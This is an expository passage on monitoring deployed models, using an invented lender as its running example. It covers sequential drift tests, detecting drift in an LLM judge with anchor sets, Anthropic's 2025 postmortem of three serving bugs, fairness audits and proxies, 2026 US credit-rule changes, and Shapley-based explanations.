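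One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. At 0.02% per test, the lender gets about four false alarms a year. But each limit is now further from normal, so a fault that moves a metric by three standard deviations is less likely to be caught quickly. Its chance of triggering an alarm on the first day falls from 66% to 24%.

The correction also requires a known number of tests, but a monitor has no planned end date. An ordinary significance test assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance and the data were tested only once. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that someone who checks a stable model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year. The expected number is 18. ADWIN has a similar problem because it limits false alarms within a single window, but the number of windows keeps growing.

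*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated a common method that reruns a significance test on a rolling window after each new observation. At the 5% level, the method raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

Sequential tests solve this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. Start with an imaginary $1 and bet against the claim that 2% of first payments go unpaid. Multiply the money by 1.5 for each missed payment and by 0.9898 for each payment made. (These are the odds of each result at a 3% rate compared with a 2% rate.) If the true rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

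$$0.02 \times 1.5 + 0.98 \times 0.9898 = 1$$

so the bettor cannot expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money $M_t$ ever grows large:

$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 1\%$, the lender raises the alarm when the $1 has grown to $100. It can check the total after every payment, for years, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%. If the rate rises to 3% on the first day, the total typically reaches $100 after about 2,100 payments, which is less than a day's worth.

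The guarantee depends on payments being independent of one another while nothing has changed. A bank outage that makes hundreds of borrowers miss a payment in the same week would violate that condition.

Changes that happen late are harder to detect. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that a model usually runs normally for a long and unknown period first, and a simple bet loses money all that time. After ten normal days the $1 is almost gone, and the lender would need about 28,000 more payments to detect a rise to 3%. Farran instead splits the dollar among many bets, one starting at each payment, and gives the bet that starts at payment $\tau$ a share of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$. The shares add up to $1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. For the lender, this would cut the 28,000 payments to about 11,000 at most.

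In 10,000 simulated trials per scenario, Farran's full method detected changes about as often as the strongest of seven standard detectors, but it was much slower when the drift affected only some kinds of input. It also ranks each new result against all earlier ones, so results from after a change gradually become part of what counts as normal, and the change becomes harder to detect if the alarm doesn't go off fairly soon.

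### Does a change in inputs mean that accuracy has fallen?

Drift statistics are useful as tripwires only if drift is related to performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested this relationship on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). They used a model that classified X-rays for 14 conditions. They tracked its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, alongside a drift detector that used the images and the model's outputs.

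When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the drift detector registered the change after a delay, but the AUROC barely moved. The same thing happened in most experiments where the researchers deliberately changed the mix of patients. Someone investigating a drift alarm would therefore usually have found little drop in average performance.

The average may have hidden some changes in performance, though. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the combined scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. The labels are also a concern because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can distort automatic labels too.

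The detector also missed some changes in the patient population. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases the researchers tried. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% before it detected the change. The researchers could not explain this difference between age groups.

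Results differ in other studies. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding-tube placement on X-rays. Its developers tested it on images from another manufacturer's equipment, from patients of other ages and from another department. Accuracy fell and the drift test reacted in all three cases, though the test reacted only weakly to the change of department. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), researchers increased an artificial drift in eight steps. Accuracy was 78.9% with no drift, 80.3% at the fourth step, 73.8% at the sixth and 77.4% at the eighth. Each figure comes from 500 samples and has a standard error of almost two points, so only the drop at the sixth step stands out, and even that is borderline. The researchers nevertheless describe the results as a consistent decline.

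The difference probably lies in what changed. New equipment alters every image the model receives, while a new mix of patients may consist of people the model already handles well. Some drift is a sign that the model is working. If the lender's model prices risky loans correctly, risky applicants will go elsewhere and the applicant pool will shift. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) repeats the general argument that an effective model should change the world it operates in.

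For these reasons, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should go off only when a measure such as accuracy gets significantly worse, not for benign shifts. That is the right goal when labels arrive quickly. When they don't, Kore and colleagues suggest using drift as a cue to pay for labels and measure performance again. A drift alarm at the lender should likewise start an investigation rather than automatic retraining.

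### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

The lender can estimate its error rate without any outcomes if its model is calibrated, meaning that 7% of the loans it rates at 7% really do default. A loan with default probability $p$ that the model expects to be repaid has a chance $p$ of proving it wrong. The expected error rate over $n$ loans is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(p_i,\ 1-p_i)$$

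For three loans rated at 2%, 5% and 11%, the expected error rate is 6%.

This method works when the mix of applicants changes but each type of applicant still behaves as before. In the credit-score example, the average predicted risk would rise from 4.2% to 4.8% as soon as the mix changed, and the actual default rate would later follow. But if applicants with a score of 680 start defaulting at 7%, the estimate for them stays at the model's 4%, because it assumes the old relationship between score and default risk still holds. A lender that relied on this method after the pandemic, when some borrowers became riskier than their scores implied, would have been falsely reassured.

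A small number of real outcomes can correct the estimate. If $\hat\ell_i$ is the estimated loss on case $i$ and $\ell_j$ the true loss on each of $n$ labelled cases, the corrected average over $N$ cases is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\ell_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\ell_j - \hat\ell_j)$$

If a model predicts that 4% of 10,000 loans will default, but the 500 loans with known outcomes defaulted 2 percentage points more often than predicted, the corrected estimate is 6%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this kind of estimate as a tripwire. The operator sets a normal level of risk and a tolerated excess, and the alarm rule limits the chance of a false alarm.

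The correction assumes that the labelled cases resemble the rest. Early loan outcomes do not, because they are skewed toward defaults, and a lender cannot label a random sample of new loans without waiting to see which ones default. The method suits tasks where someone can label a random sample on demand, such as reading X-rays.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the harder case in which no labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes such methods as promising for risk decisions whose outcomes arrive late, because they target shifts that damage performance. It also notes that nobody had yet used them to judge whether an organisation has enough evidence to keep relying on a model.

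### When another model does the scoring

No later outcome shows whether a refusal letter was good, so the lender might have a second language model, the judge, score each letter from 0 to 1. If the average score falls, either the letters have got worse or the judge has changed. If the judge runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may update it without notice.

Li's method distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the product by using an anchor set, a fixed collection of old outputs that people have already scored. The current judge keeps rescoring these anchors between its normal work. Suppose people gave one old letter 0.80, and the judge gave it 0.82 in January and gives it 0.74 now. Because the letter is the same, the judge must have changed. One sequential test monitors the scores of new letters (the main alarm), and another monitors the gap between the judge's and people's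 scores on the anchors (the anchor alarm). If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the main alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. If the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not follow within that limit, the method attributes the change to the product.

In Li's experiments, the method gave the right verdict in all 60 runs where one Gemini model replaced another as judge. It was right in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt, which also disturbed the main test. On a second task, summarising text, it was right in all 240 runs. A carefully tuned Page-Hinkley detector found the change of Gemini model only 8% of the time.

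Li openly accepts one weakness of the method. When both alarms go off close together, it always attributes them to the judge, so a real fault in the letters could go unnoticed if the judge changed at about the same time. Anchors also reveal changes in the judge only on the kinds of output they contain. If none of the lender's anchors mentions student loans, a judge that has become less careful about student loans will appear unchanged.

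Price should not be an obstacle for the lender. Li paid about $0.0016 per call to a strong judge, so scoring 3,000 letters a day would cost less than $5. A service with a hundred million outputs a day would pay $156,000 a day, and at that scale sampling becomes a useful way to save money. Li's full monitor uses a cheap judge to score every output and a strong one to score a sample, which costs about 64% as much as using the strong judge for everything.

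Li also found that pooling topics can hide a fault. When quality fell on only one topic, a test on all topics together never detected the drop, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of outputs. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same budget.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse, and for weeks the company could not tell whether anything was wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the software and hardware that run the models.

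The first bug began on August 5, when a routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens (pieces of words). At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change in how the company balanced load between servers sent many more requests the wrong way, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

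The second bug began on August 25 with a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The models occasionally chose tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

The third came from an attempted repair, deployed on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates). Since December 2024 Anthropic had used a workaround for an error that sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Engineers believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The fault appeared or disappeared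 depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled the change back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug there.

The company corrected the routing logic on September 4 and finished the rollout to its own platforms and Google Cloud by September 16. At the time of the postmortem, it was still deploying the fix on Amazon's service.

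Anthropic had evaluations and released changes to small canary groups first, but these missed the bugs. Its explanation focuses on the evaluations, which were noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports looked random. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change made that day.

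Arithmetic explains much of the rest. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose quality on them fell by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall average falls by

$$0.008 \times 20 = 0.16 \text{ points}$$

If a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, an evaluator would need more than a million scored answers before the change and as many after it for a 0.16-point drop to equal three standard errors. Even in the worst hour, the average would have fallen by only 3.2 points. The drop would be at least as hard to detect in a canary group, which handles fewer requests and would also have only about 8 in every 1,000 sent to the wrong server.

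Comparing the two types of server directly would have made the problem much easier to detect, because the full 20-point difference would have been visible. About 90 scored answers from each type would then be enough for three standard errors. Operators can rarely predict which split will matter, but server type, hardware and software version are obvious candidates, because a fault in any of them affects some users badly and others not at all. The Claude Code figure suggests another useful metric, the share of users who had at least one bad answer in a week, because sticky routing concentrates the harm on particular people and an average over requests hides this.

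Detecting the second bug required no judgement of quality. Thai characters should almost never appear in answers to English questions, so even a small rise in their count stands out. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and build tools for investigating user complaints without weakening privacy.

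## How is unfair treatment detected in a live model?

An average over all applicants can hide harm to one group, just as averages over all requests hid Anthropic's bugs. The lender could refuse more and more older applicants who would have repaid while its overall approval rate held steady. Fairness monitoring can reveal this by comparing groups.

### What to compare

The simplest comparison is the selection-rate ratio. If the lender approves a share $s_a$ of one group and $s_b$ of another, the ratio is

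$$R = \frac{s_a}{s_b}$$

In 1978, US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring. It treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. Lenders have borrowed it as a screening test, but it isn't a legal limit for credit.

Two other measures take account of who repays. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, define the gap in true-positive rates, which for the lender is

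$$\left|P(\text{approved} \mid \text{would repay},\ a) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{would repay},\ b)\right|$$

Calibration by group means that the model is calibrated for each group separately, and not just for all borrowers together.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal | When the lender can calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | The lender approves one group less often | The same day |
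| Calibration by group | Predicted risks are too high or too low for one group | After at least 120 days, and better after a year |
| Gap in true-positive rates | The lender refuses more good borrowers in one group | Only by estimation, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid |

### Why one week of approvals is not enough

Suppose 200 people aged 62 or over and 2,000 younger people apply for the lender's car loans in one week. The lender approves 50% of the older applicants and 60% of the younger ones, so the ratio is 0.83, just above four-fifths. A 95% interval for the true ratio is

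$$R \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-s_a}{n_a s_a} + \frac{1-s_b}{n_b s_b}}\right)$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of applicants. This gives about 0.72 to 0.96. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference, at least if this is the only comparison the lender makes. But the true ratio could easily be on either side of 0.8. If it really is 0.83 and the lender sets a tripwire at 0.8, the tripwire will go off in about 29% of weeks.

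Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 older applicants, so the lender has to wait for more of them, and data on more young people would hardly help. After 13 weeks at the same rates, the interval narrows to 0.80 to 0.87, and after a year to 0.82 to 0.85. However, a long window is slow to show a new fault. If the ratio fell to 0.65 last week after 12 weeks at 0.83, the quarterly figure would still be 0.82.

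Sequential tests like the bet on missed payments can also compare two groups, so the lender can check every week without waiting for a fixed window to fill. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) cites a test by Chugg and colleagues that limits false alarms over repeated checks and corrects for uneven sampling.

### A sequential audit, step by step

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed their audit for an outsider who can query a model but has to pay for each query. The auditor first chooses a tolerance $\delta$, such as a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates. After each new decision, the audit compares the best explanation of the data that breaks the tolerance with the best one that respects it:

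$$\Lambda = \ln\frac{\text{highest likelihood with a gap above } \delta}{\text{highest likelihood with a gap of at most } \delta}$$

If $\Lambda$ reaches 2.77, the violating explanation fits 16 times better and the auditor declares a violation. If it falls to −1.56, the auditor declares the model compliant. Otherwise the audit continues until the queries run out.

For the car loans, $\Lambda$ is about 0.9 after one week, so the audit continues. If the approval rates stay at 50% and 60%, the audit will declare a violation early in the fourth week. If the rates were 54% and 60%, only just outside the tolerance, detection would take about 75 weeks.

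The researchers tested the method on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using two sets of census data and comparing men with women. They shuffled each data set 20 times and allowed up to 4,000 queries per audit. These are the results for one type of model when the auditor saw only its yes-or-no predictions:

| Data and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct verdicts | No verdict |
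|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, rate of positive predictions | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California, rate of positive predictions | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California, true-positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, true-positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The audit found large gaps quickly and mostly gave no verdict when the gap was near the tolerance, which is better than a wrong verdict. Using the model's raw scores, before they are converted into probabilities, cut the California audit of positive predictions from 2,349 queries to 708. The lender has these scores for its own model. But with raw scores, the test compares average scores, and two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates. Raw scores did not consistently improve the audit of true-positive rates.

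Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed the limits of 2.77 and −1.56 from a simpler test and do not claim that these limits guarantee a particular error rate. The experiment also used fixed data and fixed models. In live use, a lender's applicants change from week to week and its model may change too, so evidence from March may not apply to the model in June.

### When the lender does not know who belongs to which group

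The lender knows its applicants' ages but probably not their race, because US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. Many use a proxy called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines an applicant's surname $s$ and neighborhood $n$ to estimate the probability of each race $r$:

$$P(r \mid s, n) \propto P(r \mid s)\,P(n \mid r)$$

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighborhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighborhood rate gives $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ and $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so the estimated probability that she is Black is $0.8/(0.8 + 0.3)$, or 73%.

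BISG assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race. It is also more informative about some groups than others, because surnames distinguish Hispanic and Asian Americans fairly well, but many Black and white Americans share the same ones. People may also change their surnames when they marry, and census figures lag behind changes in who lives in a neighborhood.

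Even accurate probabilities can give a wrong ratio. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants who each have an 80% chance of being Black and 1,000 who each have a 20% chance, and every applicant is either Black or white. The lender can count each person partly in both groups, weighted by probability, or assign each person to the more likely group.

| What approvals depend on | True ratio | Ratio with weights | Ratio with likelier group |
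|---|---|---|---|
| Race: 50% of Black and 60% of white applicants approved, wherever they live | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neighborhood: 50% approved in one set and 60% in the other, whatever their race | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If the lender favors white applicants over their Black neighbors, both methods understate the disparity, because each estimated group contains members of the other. If the lender disfavors a neighborhood but treats its residents alike, weighting measures the disparity correctly and assignment overstates it. The lender can't tell which case applies from the proxy data alone. A small sample of applicants who volunteer their race would help, provided they resemble the other applicants.

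The interval for a ratio based on BISG should also be wider than the formula above gives, because that formula treats group membership as known.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Suppose the model gives only two scores, 5% and 20%, and both are accurate in groups A and B. The lender has a 12% cut-off, so it approves everyone with a 5% score and refuses everyone else. Half of group A and 80% of group B have the lower score.

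The model is perfectly calibrated within each group, but the selection-rate ratio is $50/80$, or 0.63, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The lender also approves only 54% of group A applicants who would repay, compared with 83% in group B. To equalize approval rates, it would have to accept some group A applicants with a 20% score while refusing group B applicants with the same score, or refuse some group B applicants with a 5% score. Lenders will usually face a similar choice unless the groups default equally often or the model predicts perfectly.

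Pitsiorlas and colleagues' models show how large the trade-off can be. On the Adult data, the ordinary model had a gap of 17.2 points in positive-prediction rates and 7.5 points in true-positive rates. Training a version to equalize positive-prediction rates cut the first gap to 0.4 points but raised the second to 32.3. A monitor that tracked only positive-prediction rates would have shown the improvement and missed the wider gap in true-positive rates.

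The lender has to choose its main fairness measure before an alarm, based on the harm it wants to prevent. Calibration matters most for pricing, because borrowers pay too much interest if the model overstates their group's risk. The true-positive rate more closely reflects wrongful refusals, though the lender can only estimate it. The selection-rate ratio is the fastest of the three measures but the weakest evidence of unfairness, since it ignores real differences in risk.

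### What a team may do after a breach

A low ratio is a reason to look for its cause. Suppose an analyst finds that most of the gap in car loan approvals comes from retired applicants, who enter their pensions in a box marked "other income" that the model ignores. If the lender counts pensions as income, it will measure these applicants' ability to pay more accurately and approve more older people as a result. While the developers prepare the change, staff can review refused applications with income in that box.

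If there is no such error, the team can remove or replace one input at a time, refit the model and look for a version with similar accuracy and a smaller gap. It should not set an easier cut-off for a disadvantaged race. According to the CFPB's latest rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), considering race directly in a credit decision would typically be unlawful intentional discrimination under federal law. Age is a partial exception, because the law allows statistically sound scoring systems to use it.

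The team then has to find out whether the new model is fairer than the old one, which is hard because chance differences between groups can distort the comparison. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the old model's true-positive rate is 50% for both groups and the new model's rates are 50% and 55%, so the true gap has grown by 5 points. But with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model shows an average gap of 2 points by chance, since a difference in either direction counts as a gap. The measured increase therefore averages only 3 points. Averaging ten such periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this error.

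They also simulated 2,000 audits of models that developers had updated on a fixed schedule. Each audit covered ten periods of 1,250 cases and counted a change in the gap as real only if the change exceeded half a point. With one standard method of calculating intervals, the audits reached 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and the rest were inconclusive. With another standard method on the same data, they reached 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones. In 13 of those 43, the audit reported a reduction in the gap that had not happened. A team under pressure to show improvement could easily prefer the second method because it gives more answers.

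Ceross and Zhu recommend publishing each group's rates alongside the gap. If the lender's true-positive rate falls from 83% to 70% in group B and stays at 54% in group A, the gap shrinks by 13 points even though neither group is better off.

### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to resolve allegations about those models and other practices, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

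One allegation concerned an input called the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a school default. The attorney general said that using it lowered approval rates and worsened terms on one loan product, and that it was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. With such an input, two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history can get different offers because of how other people from their schools repaid, even though the input may predict default on average.

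The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had sent inaccurate notices to explain refusals. A "knockout rule" automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, which anyone reading the rule could have seen without statistics.

Earnest agreed to stop using the school default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies for its use of AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. The announcement does not include approval rates by group, so outsiders cannot tell how large the differences were or whether a four-fifths tripwire would have detected them.

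### US credit rules in late 2026

The allegation about school default rates is a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without a legitimate justification. This differs from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. Federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) had recognized disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB removed that recognition in a rule published on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21.

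The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the law. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied heavily on that act's phrase about making housing "otherwise unavailable", which refers to effects. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB found no language about effects in it. Opponents replied that a 1976 Senate report expressly allowed courts and agencies to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding.

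The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling yet.

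The invented lender can't ignore disparate impact in the meantime. The Fair Housing Act still covers any mortgages it offers, and state law may cover its other loans. Massachusetts relied on state as well as federal law against Earnest. New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rule since late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to overturn it (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

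### The case for monitoring groups, and the objections

Supporters of group monitoring point out that intent is hard to prove, especially when a model has learned its own rule from data. A lender's model that uses a school's default rate can disadvantage Black applicants without anyone intending it, and nothing in the input's name suggests this effect. Comparing outcomes across groups is often the only practical way to detect it.

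The main objection is that lenders who fear a bad ratio will start to make decisions by race. The CFPB gave this as one reason for its rule, and Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association makes a similar complaint about New Jersey's rule. The CFPB also worries that lenders who can't predict how a new policy will affect each group will avoid policies that would widen access to credit. Opponents of the CFPB's rule answered that its proposal contained no example of a lender considering race to avoid liability. A commenter on the other side said there was no clear evidence that disparate-impact liability had improved access to credit.

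The objection applies most strongly to automatic responses. A system that adjusted cut-offs by race until the ratio reached 0.8 would do what the CFPB fears. Measuring the ratio after the decisions and then looking for a missing pension field does not use anyone's race to make a decision. Lenders who supported the new rule also seem to see some value in measurement, since several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using proxies to study their applicants.

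The statistical objections are harder to answer. A small lender may never have enough applicants from some groups to distinguish a ratio of 0.75 from one of 0.85, and using BISG can shift the ratio by that much. For those groups, the lender would learn more by reading a sample of refused applications than by calculating another weekly ratio.

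## What do explanations add once a model is in use?

When the ratio of approvals between two groups falls or too many borrowers miss a payment, a lender knows that something has changed but not which input is responsible. Feature attribution, which measures each input's contribution to one output, can narrow down the possibilities. Lenders also use attributions to tell applicants why they were declined, and some teams monitor attributions for signs that a model has started relying on different inputs.

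### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

The most popular attribution methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team and the prediction is the winnings. If $F$ is the set of $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known, then input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

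The bracket is the change in the prediction when input $i$ becomes known. The fraction in front averages this change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

The applicant the lender declined on June 3 had a predicted risk of 13%. Suppose the model uses only her debt-to-income ratio and her credit score. The average prediction for all applicants is 4%. It would be 9% if only her debt ratio were known, and 6% if only her credit score were known.

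| Order | Debt ratio adds | Credit score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio known first | 5 points (4% to 9%) | 4 points (9% to 13%) |
| Credit score known first | 7 points (6% to 13%) | 2 points (4% to 6%) |
| Average | 6 points | 3 points |

The contributions always add up to the gap between her prediction and the average, here 9 points. With 100 inputs there are $2^{100}$ sets to consider, so software has to estimate the values from a sample or exploit the structure of the model. TreeSHAP does the latter for models built from decision trees.

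### Tracing an alarm to an input

Because contributions add up for each applicant, their averages add up too. The faulty code that counted student loans twice affected 6,000 of 30,000 applications. If it raised their predicted risk by 4 points on average, as it did for the applicant above, the average prediction across all applications rose by 0.8 points. An analyst who compares average contributions before and after June 1 might find that the debt ratio accounts for 0.7 of those points and the credit score for 0.1, and would then check the code that calculates the debt ratio first. The analyst must average the signed contributions, because averages of absolute values would not add up to the change.

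Comparing the inputs directly would also have revealed the higher debt ratios. Attribution is more useful when many inputs change at once, because an input that hardly affects the predictions gets a small attribution however much it changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies attribution to supply-chain forecasts and reports that changes in attributions identify the causes of drift better than forecast errors alone.

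An analyst can't use attribution to tell a coding error from applicants who actually have more debt, so the lineage record is still needed. Attribution also can't reveal what a model leaves out. The pensions that retired applicants entered under "other income" would have a contribution of zero because the model didn't use that box.

### Reasons for a declined applicant

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, American lenders must give declined applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and those reasons must describe factors the model actually scored. The commentary sets no maximum but describes more than four reasons as unlikely to help. Lenders have 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of their decision. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the regulation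 as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum.

The commentary allows two ways of choosing the reasons, which can produce different reasons for the same applicant. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
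|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 45 | 32 |
| Payment history | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Time in job | 10 | 15 | 15 |

This applicant's largest shortfall is in debt (25 points) when compared with all applicants, but in payment history (15 points) when compared with those who just passed. With dozens of factors, the choice of comparison group can determine which four appear in the letter. Shapley values require the same choice because they measure each factor's contribution relative to an average. The applicants who just passed are probably the better comparison for someone who wants to know how to qualify. The commentary also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar.

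The CFPB said in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It withdrew the circular and many other guidance documents in a May 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025), but this did not change the regulation. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three changes to the 2026 credit rule, and notices to declined applicants are not among them.

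A notice can meet these requirements and still not reveal an error. The lender could tell the June 3 applicant that it declined her because of her "debt-to-income ratio". The model did score that ratio, and the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She would not learn that the lender had calculated the ratio as 36% when the correct figure was 25%.

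Colorado's new law would help her more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and offer a way to correct errors. The state has since adopted rules that define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

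European law also aims to let people contest a decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. SmarterArticles adds that EU consumer-credit rules in force since November 20, 2026 let applicants request an explanation and a human review. Those rules apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision.

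The court's suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which differs from an attribution. Correcting the June 3 applicant's debt ratio to 25% lowers her predicted risk by 4 points, to 9%. The ratio's Shapley value was 6, not 4, because it is calculated relative to the average applicant rather than to her correct figures. If risk rises evenly with the ratio, the lender could have told her that it would have approved a ratio of 33%. She could have checked that against her own payments and complained.

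### Measuring a change in reliance

Attribution drift is a change in how much each input contributes across many predictions. SageMaker Clarify, an Amazon tool, measures it with a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares the ranking of inputs in live data with their ranking in training data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula:

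$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the input ranked $i$-th in training, $f'_i$ is the input ranked $i$-th in live data, and $a$ is an input's attribution in training. The logarithm gives the top ranks more weight. If the ranking stays the same, the score is 1.

Suppose the lender's training attributions are 0.5 for credit score, 0.3 for debt ratio and 0.2 for income, and the live order is the reverse. Then

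$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{0.2/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.5/2}{0.5/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2} = \frac{0.639}{0.789} \approx 0.81$$

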